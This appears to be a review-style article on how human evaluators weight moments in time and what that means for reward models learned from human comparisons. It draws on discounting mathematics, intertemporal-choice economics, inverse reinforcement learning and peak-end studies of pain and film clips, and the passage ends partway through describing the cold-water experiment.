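# Hidden time weighting in human evaluations of agent behaviour

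## Time weights, discounting and learning from comparisons

Time weighting means counting some moments more than others in an overall judgment. When a passenger gives a twenty-minute taxi ride a single rating, a missed turn at the end may affect the rating more than ten smooth minutes at the start. Raters seldom state these weights and may not know they have them, so researchers have to infer them from the ratings.

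Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists came to the subject by studying how people sum up an episode of pain or pleasure from memory. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and its designers traditionally wrote the rule for reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative in which people judge samples of the program's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions become the reward. If those people give some moments more weight than others, that unevenness becomes part of the training data. Its effect depends on the mathematics that turns judgments into rewards, which has time weights of its own.

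### Trajectory, reward and return

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number measuring how good that step was. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions. A clip is a piece cut from a trajectory (most papers write "segment").

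The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards along a trajectory after shrinking the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now adds 0.59 to the return if γ = 0.9, and 1 if γ = 1. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, likens the return to the present discounted value of a stream of payments.

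The discount factor γ is easier to interpret when converted to an effective horizon or a half-life. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. For γ = 0.9 this is 10, so the endless stream has the same value as ten undiscounted steps. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its value, ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps.

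| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.61 |
| 0.9993 | about 1,430 | about 990 | 0.97 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, which gives a horizon of ten steps, about 35 percent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. The horizon's length in time depends on how long each step lasts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.95, which corresponds to a horizon of two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of a program that played the video game Dota 2, a step took 0.133 seconds of game time and γ = 0.9993 gave a horizon of about three minutes, in games that could last tens of thousands of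 steps. When the researchers resumed training their already skilled agent with longer horizons, up to between six and twelve minutes, it won more often, though the gains tapered off.

Changing γ can change what the agent does even when every reward stays fixed. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must choose between two branches. One branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². This is zero at γ = 0, where the agent ignores the future, and at γ = 1, where the loss cancels the gain. In between, the return is positive because the loss comes later and is discounted more than the gain, and it peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The agent takes this branch at intermediate values of γ and the other branch at very low or very high values.

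### How comparisons train a reward model

People find it easier to pick the better of two half-finished robot backflips than to score each one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues based their method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) on that observation. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

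From these answers the researchers fitted a reward model, a neural network that takes what the agent observed and did at one step and returns a predicted reward r̂. Add up r̂ over all the steps of a clip and the result is the clip's partial return, S. The link between partial returns and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

P(evaluator prefers clip 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

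Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap in points gives one player's chance of beating the other. If the two clips have equal sums, the predicted probability is 50 percent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 percent, and a lead of 2 makes it 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log P over the choices people made. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a 73 percent chance. The penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose clip 1 and 1.31 if the evaluator chose clip 2. In the second case, the adjustment lowers the rewards of steps in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2. A separate learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much r̂ as possible, and the agent's new behaviour provides new clips.

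Only the difference S₁ − S₂ enters the formula, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length. Comparisons of such clips therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero before giving them to the agent. The zero point matters for an agent that can lengthen or shorten its own episodes, because it determines whether an extra step adds to the return or subtracts from it.

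The plain sum in S also assumes that the first step of a clip influences the evaluator's choice exactly as much as the last, and a dull step as much as a dramatic one. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that leaving out discounting amounts to treating the human as "indifferent about when things happen in the trajectory segment", and add that one could reasonably discount explicitly or infer the human's discount function from the data. The simplification probably matters little for a clip of a second or two, but it was also used well beyond such short clips. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) list equal weights among the common assumptions of earlier work and argue that they may be wrong. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes rewards, or partial sums of them, as the common interpretation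 of preferences in models trained to reason.

Kaufmann and colleagues write the same formula with discounted returns, so that step h of a trajectory has weight γʰ. The weights are then no longer equal, but they decrease towards the end of the trajectory. This version therefore fits an evaluator whose memory favours the end even worse than the plain sum does.

For chat assistants, by contrast, Lambert explains that developers usually treat a whole reply as a single action, give it one score, and set γ = 1. The reward model reads the complete reply and computes the score from its internal state at the last token. Because the score isn't a sum over steps, the parts of a reply need not count equally, and the model can reproduce whatever weighting the evaluators applied, good or bad.

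### Three things called discounting

"Discounting" can refer to an evaluator's impatience, an evaluator's uneven memory, or a setting in the agent's training code. These are different quantities, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

Impatience, or forward discounting, concerns outcomes that have not happened yet. A person who is indifferent between 90 dollars tomorrow and 100 dollars the day after has a discount factor of 0.9 per day. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives two interpretations of the discount factor γ as a property of the environment. It can represent the time value of rewards or the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the process. If the process has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted total. A person who sees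 a one-in-ten chance of losing the later payment therefore makes the same choices as one who dislikes waiting.

Lopsided memory concerns a sequence that is already complete, such as a clip the evaluator has watched or a month they have lived through. If the final minutes dominate the verdict, the cause must be memory, attention or a belief about what endings mean. A preference for early rewards cannot explain it, because the evaluator has nothing left to wait for. The simplest form is recency weighting, in which a moment's weight shrinks by a recency factor b for each step back from the end. The last step has weight 1, the one before it b, and the one before that b².

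Forward discounting from the start of a trajectory gives the first step the most weight, whereas recency weighting gives it the least. If weights shrink by a factor of b with each step backwards, they grow by a factor of 1/b with each step forwards. Reproducing a recency factor of 0.8 with the discounted return would therefore require a γ of 1.25, which is outside its permitted range. Describing strong recency in a set of ratings as heavy discounting by the evaluators gets the direction of the weighting wrong.

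Engineers use a discount factor, γ, primarily to keep the return finite when an episode has no fixed end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) treats 0.99 as the default and says that too low a value makes the agent short-sighted, while γ = 1 can make learning unstable. In its own experiments, larger factors made planning easier but learning less steady. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that recent work treats γ as a hyperparameter, a number that engineers tune to improve training. They can choose it without consulting evaluators. Christiano and colleagues, for example, kept the settings that had worked well on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and adjusted only a bonus that encourages exploration. Earlier engineering practice therefore determined how far ahead the agent looked for reward, even though the contractors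 determined which moments earned it.

All three can therefore operate in the same system with different values. An evaluator may be patient about the future and forgetful about the past while training an agent whose γ comes from a configuration file.

### A judgment as a weighted sum

One expression covers most of the possibilities. Let uₜ be how good moment t was in the evaluator's eyes, and wₜ its time weight. The overall judgment J of an episode with T moments is

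J = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_T u_T

Setting every weight wₜ to 1 gives the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula, and setting every weight to 1/T gives the average, which ignores the episode's length. Recency weighting sets wₜ = b^(T−t). An evaluator who stops watching at step 20 gives zero weight to everything after it, including consequences that were not yet visible.

The peak-end rule, the best known proposal from psychology, puts all the weight on two moments:

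J = α × (most intense moment) + (1 − α) × (last moment)

For a painful episode, the most intense moment is the worst one. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) states the rule in this general form, as a weighted average, while *Random walkers with extreme value memory* (2015) uses the simple mean, α = ½. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on pain and other short episodes. The rule differs from recency weighting in two ways. Its weights depend on content, because the peak can't be identified until every moment has been seen. It also ignores duration, so adding a hundred moments in the middle, each milder than the peak, doesn't change J, whereas each one would change a plain sum.

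Machine learning researchers have added such weights to the comparison formula. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the partial return with Σ wₜr̂ₜ, giving more influential steps larger weights, and cites Kahneman for the idea that people judge by a few salient moments. Kim and colleagues also cite him, and use a network that computes each weight from the entire clip, so a step's weight can depend on what came after it, as a peak-end weight must. Their formula reduces to the ordinary one when every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step.

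The choice probability depends on the weights and estimated rewards only through their products wₜr̂ₜ. A moment may sway evaluators because it was very good or because they gave it undue attention, and the product can be the same in both cases. The modeller can use comparisons to separate weight from reward only by restricting one of them, for instance by letting weight depend only on position and reward only on the state and action. This restriction is an assumption about people, and the same comparisons can be used to check it only to a limited extent.

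### Two agents and one choice

For example, an evaluator watches agents A and B work for ten steps each and judges every step out of ten. Agent A scores 5 at every step, while agent B scores 2 at each of the first eight steps and 9 at each of the last two.

The scores sum to 50 for A and 34 for B. Under the peak-end rule, whatever the value of α, A gets 5, because its peak and end are both 5, and B gets 9. An evaluator who sums the scores therefore picks A, while one who judges by peak and end picks B, though both saw the same twenty scores.

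Recency weighting can go either way. B is worse than A by 3 points in each of the first eight steps and better by 4 in each of the last two, so B comes out ahead when

4(1 + b) > 3(b² + b³ + … + b⁹)

At b = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 24, so A wins. As b falls, the early steps count for less, and the right side shrinks much faster than the left. The two sides are equal at b ≈ 0.78. The table shows the same comparison using weighted averages, with weights that sum to 1. A's average is 5 for every value of b.

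| Recency factor b | B's weighted average | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | A |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | A |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | A |
| 0.67 | 5.9 | B |
| 0.4 | 7.9 | B |

A single choice of B thus bounds the evaluator's implicit discount rate. If the evaluator weights moments by recency, each step back from the end reduces a moment's weight by at least 22 percent, which gives a half-life of under 2.8 steps. Forward discounting cannot explain the choice. Because A's advantage comes first, A scores higher for every γ between 0 and 1, and B scores higher only if γ is above 1.28.

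The first choice bounds the recency factor b on only one side, but a further comparison can bound it on the other. If B's two 9s are replaced with 7s, recency weighting favours B only when b is below about 0.64. An evaluator who chose B over A with the 9s, but A over B with the 7s, would have a recency factor between 0.64 and 0.78. That pair of choices would also count against the peak-end rule, which still favours B with the 7s, scoring it 7 against A's 5.

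We can tell the two accounts apart more directly by moving the 9s to the middle, so that agent C scores 9 at steps five and six and 2 at every other step. With α = ½, the peak-end rule gives C a score of (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5, so an evaluator who follows it prefers C to A. An evaluator who weights recent steps more heavily prefers A for every b, because C is worse than A at the end, where the weight is greatest. Evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so a serious estimate needs many choices instead of one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 percent chance that a contractor had answered at random.

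The nearest evidence on whether a recency factor below 0.78 is plausible comes from studies of people's own moods. Participants made a series of choices for rewards and rated their happiness along the way, and the researchers fitted a "forgetting factor" with the same form as b, counted in trials. The mean was 0.40 in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, where the model explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and 0.67 in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across people. Both means are below 0.78, on B's side of the threshold, but the spread in the second study is wide enough to put many individuals on A's side. Rating one's current happiness also differs from judging how well an agent did over ten steps, and there is no fixed conversion between a trial in a gambling task and a step of an agent's work.

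It is not even settled whether evaluators give more weight to early or late events. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* compares a recency model of this kind with a primacy model, in which people's expectations are the average of all outcomes so far. Early outcomes have more influence in the primacy model because the first outcome enters every average, while the latest enters only one. An evaluator who gave the early steps the most weight would prefer A to B by a wider margin than the plain average implies.

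## Choices between sooner and later rewards

Most measurements of how people weigh time come from experiments about money. A participant chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and the researcher calculates the discount rate that would make the two equally valuable. Both payments are in the future, so this rate measures forward discounting. It may be a poor estimate of how short-sighted an evaluator is, because it depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question and can change sign when people judge a whole sequence.

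### From a choice to a rate

Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 120 dollars in a year. The implicit annual rate ρ solves 100 = 120/(1 + ρ), so it is 20 percent, and the discount factor is 1/1.2, or 0.83 per year. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) applies the same reasoning to purchases. If a buyer is indifferent between a cheaper appliance and one that costs 100 dollars more but saves 20 dollars of electricity a year for ten years, the implicit rate is 15.1 percent, because at that rate the ten years of savings are worth 100 dollars today.

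A single choice again gives only a bound on the rate, at least 20 percent for someone who takes the 100 dollars, so researchers offer a series of pairs or ask participants to fill in the amount that would make two options equal. A filled-in amount gives an exact rate, but the rate can depend on which amount is left blank. When researchers asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as 100 dollars today, the median answer was 10,000 dollars, which implies a rate of about 17 percent a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as 100 dollars in thirty years, the median was 50 dollars, which implies about 2 percent.

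### Constant and falling rates

Exponential discounting multiplies an outcome's value by the same factor for each unit of delay, as γ does in an agent's return. Paul Samuelson proposed it as a model of human choice in 1937, but he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way.

People's answers do not fit a constant rate. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked how much money people would need in a month, a year or ten years to match 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20, 50 and 100 dollars, and the corresponding annual rates are 345, 120 and 19 percent. (These figures assume continuous compounding. With the simpler formula above, 50 dollars after a year would give 233 percent, so published rates are hard to compare without their formulas.)

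In hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. In its common form, an outcome at delay d has the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. The quasi-hyperbolic form keeps a constant factor δ per period but also multiplies every delayed outcome by a factor β, giving the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. Economists call a β below 1 present bias.

Both forms allow a preference reversal, in which the same person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. A constant daily discount factor cannot produce both choices, because the first requires a factor below 0.909 and the second requires one above it.

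| Form of discounting | 100 now against 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days against 110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.9 per day | 100 against 99 | 4.24 against 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per day | 100 against 91.7 | 14.3 against 15.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 1 | 100 against 82.5 | 75 against 82.5 |

Experimenters have found such reversals in people and in pigeons. But Frederick and colleagues point out that the participants expressed both preferences at the same time. It is a further assumption that they would change their minds once the thirty days had passed.

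The discount rate may also seem to fall with delay because people discount more per month over short intervals, whenever those intervals start. Daniel Read (2001) measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month intervals within that period. The three intervals gave roughly equal rates, so the rate did not decline with distance from the present, but together they implied more discounting than the single 24-month measurement. The comparison across studies also gives little support for hyperbolic discounting. When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, the correlation between the horizon and the discount factor was almost exactly zero.

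### How far the estimates differ

Frederick and colleagues tabulated 42 studies, published between 1978 and 2002, whose annual rates ran from −6 percent to infinity. The range did not narrow as the years went by. A few of their entries give an idea of it:

| What people chose between | Delays | Implicit annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical states of health | 1 day to 10 years | 0% |
| Safer jobs and better-paid, riskier ones | not defined | 10% to 12% |
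| A lump sum and an annuity, on leaving the US military | none to 22 years | 0% to 71% |
| Hypothetical sums of money | 3 months to 10 years | 7% to 345% |
| Real sums of money | 1 day to 1 month | 159% to 5,747% |

*Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) later pooled the estimates statistically. It found signs that unintuitive results were less likely to be published, and after correcting for this it put the mean annual rate at 0.33. With annual compounding, that is a discount factor of about 0.75 per year and a half-life of nearly two and a half years. This average is of limited use for predicting the result of any one study, because the studies differ so much. The paper reports that people are less patient about health than about money, that negative framing is associated with more patience, and that laboratory and field experiments give systematically different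 results.

Present bias is modest for money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate β at 0.938 for money (95 percent interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The money estimate is too close to 1 to produce the textbook reversal. If a person with a β of 0.938 chooses between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow, and a day's delay doesn't otherwise reduce a reward's value, the 110 is worth about 103 now and the person waits. With a β of 0.750, it would be worth 82.50 and the person would take the 100.

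The pattern also appears outside rich countries and student samples. Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, using local currencies, and found the familiar anomalies at consistent rates. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World* gives a sample question, 500 dollars today or 550 in twelve months, where taking the 500 implies a discount rate of at least 10 percent. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others, but economic inequality and broader financial circumstances correlated with people's choices. Apparent attitudes to time may therefore partly be responses to circumstances, though a correlation cannot establish this.

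### Risk, inflation and interest

A discount rate computed from dated payments reflects every reason a person has for wanting the money earlier, including impatience and the risk that a delayed payment will never arrive. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82 percent took the immediate sum. When each payment had only a 50 percent chance of being made, 39 percent of another group chose the earlier one. Apparently much of the appeal of the immediate payment was its certainty.

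Inflation has a similar effect, because the later dollars buy less. Curved utility does too, because a second hundred dollars usually adds less satisfaction than the first. Someone indifferent between 100 dollars this year and 200 next year has a discount rate of 100 percent in dollars. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, the 200 dollars bring only 1.41 times as much satisfaction as the 100, and the rate falls to 41 percent.

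Money also differs from consumption. A person who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate and spend the money whenever they like, so their choice would not depend on their patience. In practice people do not behave like this. When the US military offered departing personnel a lump sum or an annuity, the two were generally worth the same at a discount rate of 17.5 percent, while the interest rate was 7 percent. Over half the officers and over 90 percent of enlisted personnel still took the lump sum. The annuity did not adjust for inflation, but inflation had averaged only about 4 percent.

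A 1989 study has several of these problems. Its respondents, who had experienced three-digit inflation, imagined arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute that was temporarily short of funds, and said how much they would want if they had to wait. Their answers implied discount rates of 9 to 60 percent, but Frederick and colleagues think risk, inflation and the other confounds might explain all of this discounting. They suspect that many measured rates would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, without these influences.

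### Sequences that improve

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that people often want to save the best experience for last, which a simple preference for having good things early would not predict. Of 95 Harvard students, 86 percent preferred a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant to one at a local Greek restaurant. Of these students, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the choice was between French then Greek and Greek then French, 57 percent put the French dinner last. The effect was the same when "dinner at home" replaced the Greek restaurant, even though most people eat at home on most nights anyway.

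The spacing of events also affects which one people want first. Visitors to a Chicago museum had to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 percent saw the aunt first. When the visits were six months apart, 52 percent did. When both visits were six months away but a week apart, 83 percent did. A single discount rate cannot fit these answers, since it would have to be negative over a week and close to zero over half a year.

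Loewenstein and Prelec had 52 people rate 30 orderings of one very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring weekends. They fitted a discounted sum to each person's ratings and allowed the discount factor to exceed 1. The factor was above 1 for 65 percent of participants, and its mean was 1.23 per weekend. At that mean, the fifth weekend counted 2.3 times as much as the first, which is equivalent to a recency factor of 0.81 in the terms used for completed sequences. Participants had not lived through these weekends, so fading memories cannot explain their ratings.

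Even with a factor above 1, the discounted sum fitted poorly. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.38, and it fell to 0.08 when the factor could not exceed 1. The researchers' own formula reached about 0.5 to 0.6. It compares the satisfaction received by each date with what an even spread would have provided by then:

value = Σuₜ + aΣdₜ + sΣ|dₜ|

Here uₜ is the satisfaction in period t, and dₜ is how far the running total is below what an even spread would have given by then. A positive a raises the value of sequences that put the good things later, and a negative s lowers the value of bunched ones. The mean estimates were a = 0.28 and s = −0.13. In an illustration with three periods, these estimates give an improving sequence (0, 1, 2) a value of 3.30, a level one (1, 1, 1) a value of 3 and a declining one (2, 1, 0) a value of 2.18, although all three have the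 same sum.

This preference also depends on how it is measured. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, note that nearly all earlier studies had asked people to choose between sequences or rate them, which draws attention to the trend, and they tried other methods. When people distributed 30 massages, films or headaches over eight years, about half the allocations were flat, and the rest were evenly divided between improving and declining. The preference also disappeared when people set prices. When choosing between two orders of three unpleasant tasks, 73 percent wanted the worst first, but people who named the payment they would need asked for about the same in either order. Participants also considered eating three ounces of ketchup for money. Given a choice of dates, 81 percent wanted to do it that day, but only 14 percent of those naming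 a price asked for less to do it that day than on the later dates.

Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that each procedure brings some motives to mind and suppresses others. They also doubt that the aunt experiment shows much about sequences themselves, because people may just want to get an unpleasant visit over with. The effect of procedure is awkward for reward learning because evaluators supply comparisons and ratings, the formats in which the preference for improvement is strongest.

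### Why these rates do not transfer to ratings

Using the average rate of 0.33 a year as the time weighting in a reward model would have almost no effect on Christiano and colleagues' clips, which last one to two seconds. At that rate, the end of a two-second clip counts about two parts in a hundred million less than its beginning. Even the highest finite rate in the table above, 5,747 percent, makes a difference of less than one part in a million. If an evaluator's ratings show noticeable time weighting within a clip, impatience about money is not the cause.

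The numbers are less absurd for longer episodes, but an evaluator watching a recording is not waiting for a reward, and the risk, interest and inflation that raise discount rates for money have no obvious counterpart. The evaluator sees a sequence, often with a visible trend, and the evidence suggests that people prefer sequences that improve. This preference would favour an agent that starts badly and recovers over one that performs equally well throughout. People also overweight the recent part of someone else's record, which would have a similar effect.

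People can also ignore a delay when they have nothing to compare it with. In one experiment that Frederick and colleagues describe, students who each saw only one version of a 100-dollar restaurant certificate valued it about equally whether it was valid immediately or only after six months. Students asked about changing the date would pay 10 dollars to bring it forward, or wanted 23 dollars to put it off. An evaluator who scores a single plan may likewise ignore a delay that would have mattered in a side-by-side comparison.

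Money-or-later evidence applies more directly when people make choices for themselves and an algorithm tries to work out what they want.

### Inferring goals from impatient people

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the person's discount rate is a free parameter that the modeller must either assume or fit.

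A wrong assumption about the discount factor distorts the inferred goals even when the person's factor is constant. Suppose a reward worth 15 to them is two steps away and one worth 10 is available now. With a factor of 0.7 per step, the later reward is worth 15 × 0.49 = 7.35 now, so they take the 10. An algorithm that is given the value of the immediate reward but assumes a factor of 0.95 infers that the later one is worth at most 10/0.9025, or about 11.1. If it must then choose for the person between that reward and one worth 12, both available immediately, it picks the 12, although the person values the other at 15. Assuming too low a factor makes distant rewards look more valuable than they are. Observing choices about the same reward at several delays would help separate its value from the discount, because only the discount changes with the delay.

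Hyperbolic discounting adds another difficulty, because people may abandon their own plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates this with a simulated woman, Alice, who walks towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. There was a closer donut store when she set out, so her route makes little sense for a donut lover or a cafe lover, but it does make sense for a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose the donut is worth 10 and the cafe 16, with k = 1. When the donut is three steps away and the cafe four, their discounted values are 10/4 = 2.5 and 16/5 = 3.2, so she heads for the cafe. At the donut store's door, the values are 10 and 16/2 = 8, so she goes in.

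Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee the change. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store. Their algorithm calculates how probable each of many possible agents is, given the observed path. These agents differ in their preferences, beliefs, k, type and tendency to make random errors. In one test, an agent chose the donut store twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe.

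The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants who already had evidence that the agent liked the cafe rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Other participants, who lacked that evidence, more often mentioned simple preferences or false beliefs, such as the agent not knowing about the closer store. For the three visits, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) inferred a preference for the cafe. That is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it counts against the idea that people just infer a preference for whatever was chosen most often.

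The undiscounted preference may also not be the right thing to recover. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that correcting a client's inconsistencies may be a useful service for an artificial adviser. But Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from the standard discounting model usually do not regard this as a mistake, even after someone points it out, and that it probably is not one. An assistant that always steered Alice to the cafe would favour one of her preferences over another. Human judgments about Alice do not resolve this, and Evans and colleagues themselves call finding a better standard a priority.

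Later theory suggests that a better model of the person may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically or in some other non-exponential way, inverse reinforcement learning cannot, in general, extract enough information from their behaviour to identify the optimal policy, which is the best course of action given what they value. The 0.59 in the donut example may therefore not be due to too little data. More observations of the same kind might still fit several incompatible sets of preferences, and the modeller would need another source of evidence, such as asking the person.

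In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop a different assumption, that the person already knows how to get what they want. They model someone who starts with poor choices and improves, and they prove that some algorithms can recover the reward function in certain versions of this problem, while no such guarantee is possible in others. The paper does not cover discounting, but learning is an alternative explanation for mixed choices like those in the donut test, where the agent went to the cafe on the second of three outings and to the donut store on the other two. The agent may have gone to the cafe because it had escaped temptation, or because it was still finding out which place was better.

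## The cold-water, colonoscopy and short-film studies

In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure how people weight the moments of a past experience. They recorded how people felt from moment to moment, asked for one overall judgment afterwards, and worked out which moments predicted that judgment. The most intense moment and the last moment predicted it well, and the length of the experience hardly mattered. The pattern has a lot of support, but it is less clear that people form their judgments by combining the peak and the end, because a plain average of all the moments predicts those judgments about as well.

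The researchers compared these judgments with what they called temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding painful moments to an episode can only make the whole worse and adding pleasant moments can only make it better. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) defend the principle with an example about painful injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth, then total suffering is a sum. The partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula obeys the same principle, provided that bad moments have negative rewards, but human judgments often violate it.

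### Films of two lengths

Fredrickson and Kahneman chose twelve plotless film clips, six pleasant and six unpleasant, and made a short version of each from roughly its first third. The pleasant clips included penguins diving off a glacier, and the unpleasant ones included an amputation. The short versions averaged 33 seconds and the long ones 97. Each of 32 students saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one. While watching, they moved a knob to show how good or bad they felt, and after each clip they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

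Tripling the length of the pleasant films raised the average rating from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the unpleasant films, it raised average discomfort from 55.2 to 65.3, which was statistically significant. But the students also felt worse as the unpleasant films went on, so the longer versions reached more intense discomfort. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the end, the correlation between duration and overall judgment was 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. They use "duration neglect" to mean that length may change how people feel during an episode but has little or no further effect on their overall judgment.

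The students had noticed the difference in length. They estimated that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones, when they actually lasted about three times as long.

Two of the pleasant films seemed to violate monotonicity. Viewers of a film of waves breaking on a beach reported positive feelings throughout, yet the long version scored 45.2 and the short one 50.9. The drop was smaller for a film of a puppy. But only 16 people saw each version, and ratings varied by about 20 points from person to person, so these two gaps are weak evidence on their own.

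In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the films after seeing all of them. Half knew beforehand that they would be ranking them. For unpleasant films, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among the students who knew and 0.12 among those who didn't. This suggests that duration matters less when people judge from memory, though the difference was only marginally significant. None of these students used the knob to report their feelings, so reporting cannot have caused them to neglect duration.

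### Why adding pain can improve a judgment

Fredrickson and Kahneman borrow an image from the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that memory takes photographs, not films. On their account, a person who looks back on an episode recalls a few moments, usually the most intense and the last, and averages how good or bad they were. A photograph does not show how long a scene lasted, so the average does not depend on duration. Adding a stretch of mild pain can also make a painful episode seem less bad, because it lowers the average.

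An earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman (1992) shows the effect with numerical ratings. Participants read lists of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly made every five minutes, and judged each episode as a whole. They considered the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Which is worse? |
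|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | The longer |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | The shorter |
| Peak-end, α = ½ | 8 | 6 | The shorter |

Across all the episodes, peak and end together accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the judgments, and duration added 3 percent.

A recency-weighted sum can also favour the longer sequence, if the recency factor b is low enough. The longer one is less bad when

4 + 8b + 5b² + 2b³ < 8 + 5b + 2b²

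which holds for b below about 0.67. Each five minutes would have to reduce a moment's weight by about a third or more, so that the weight halved in under nine minutes. These participants had the numbers in front of them, though, so forgetting cannot be the reason for such a steep decline.

### Sixty seconds of cold water, or ninety

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would choose extra pain for themselves. They had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand. It began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still painful. Half the students had the short trial first. All the students expected a third trial, and the experimenter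 let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

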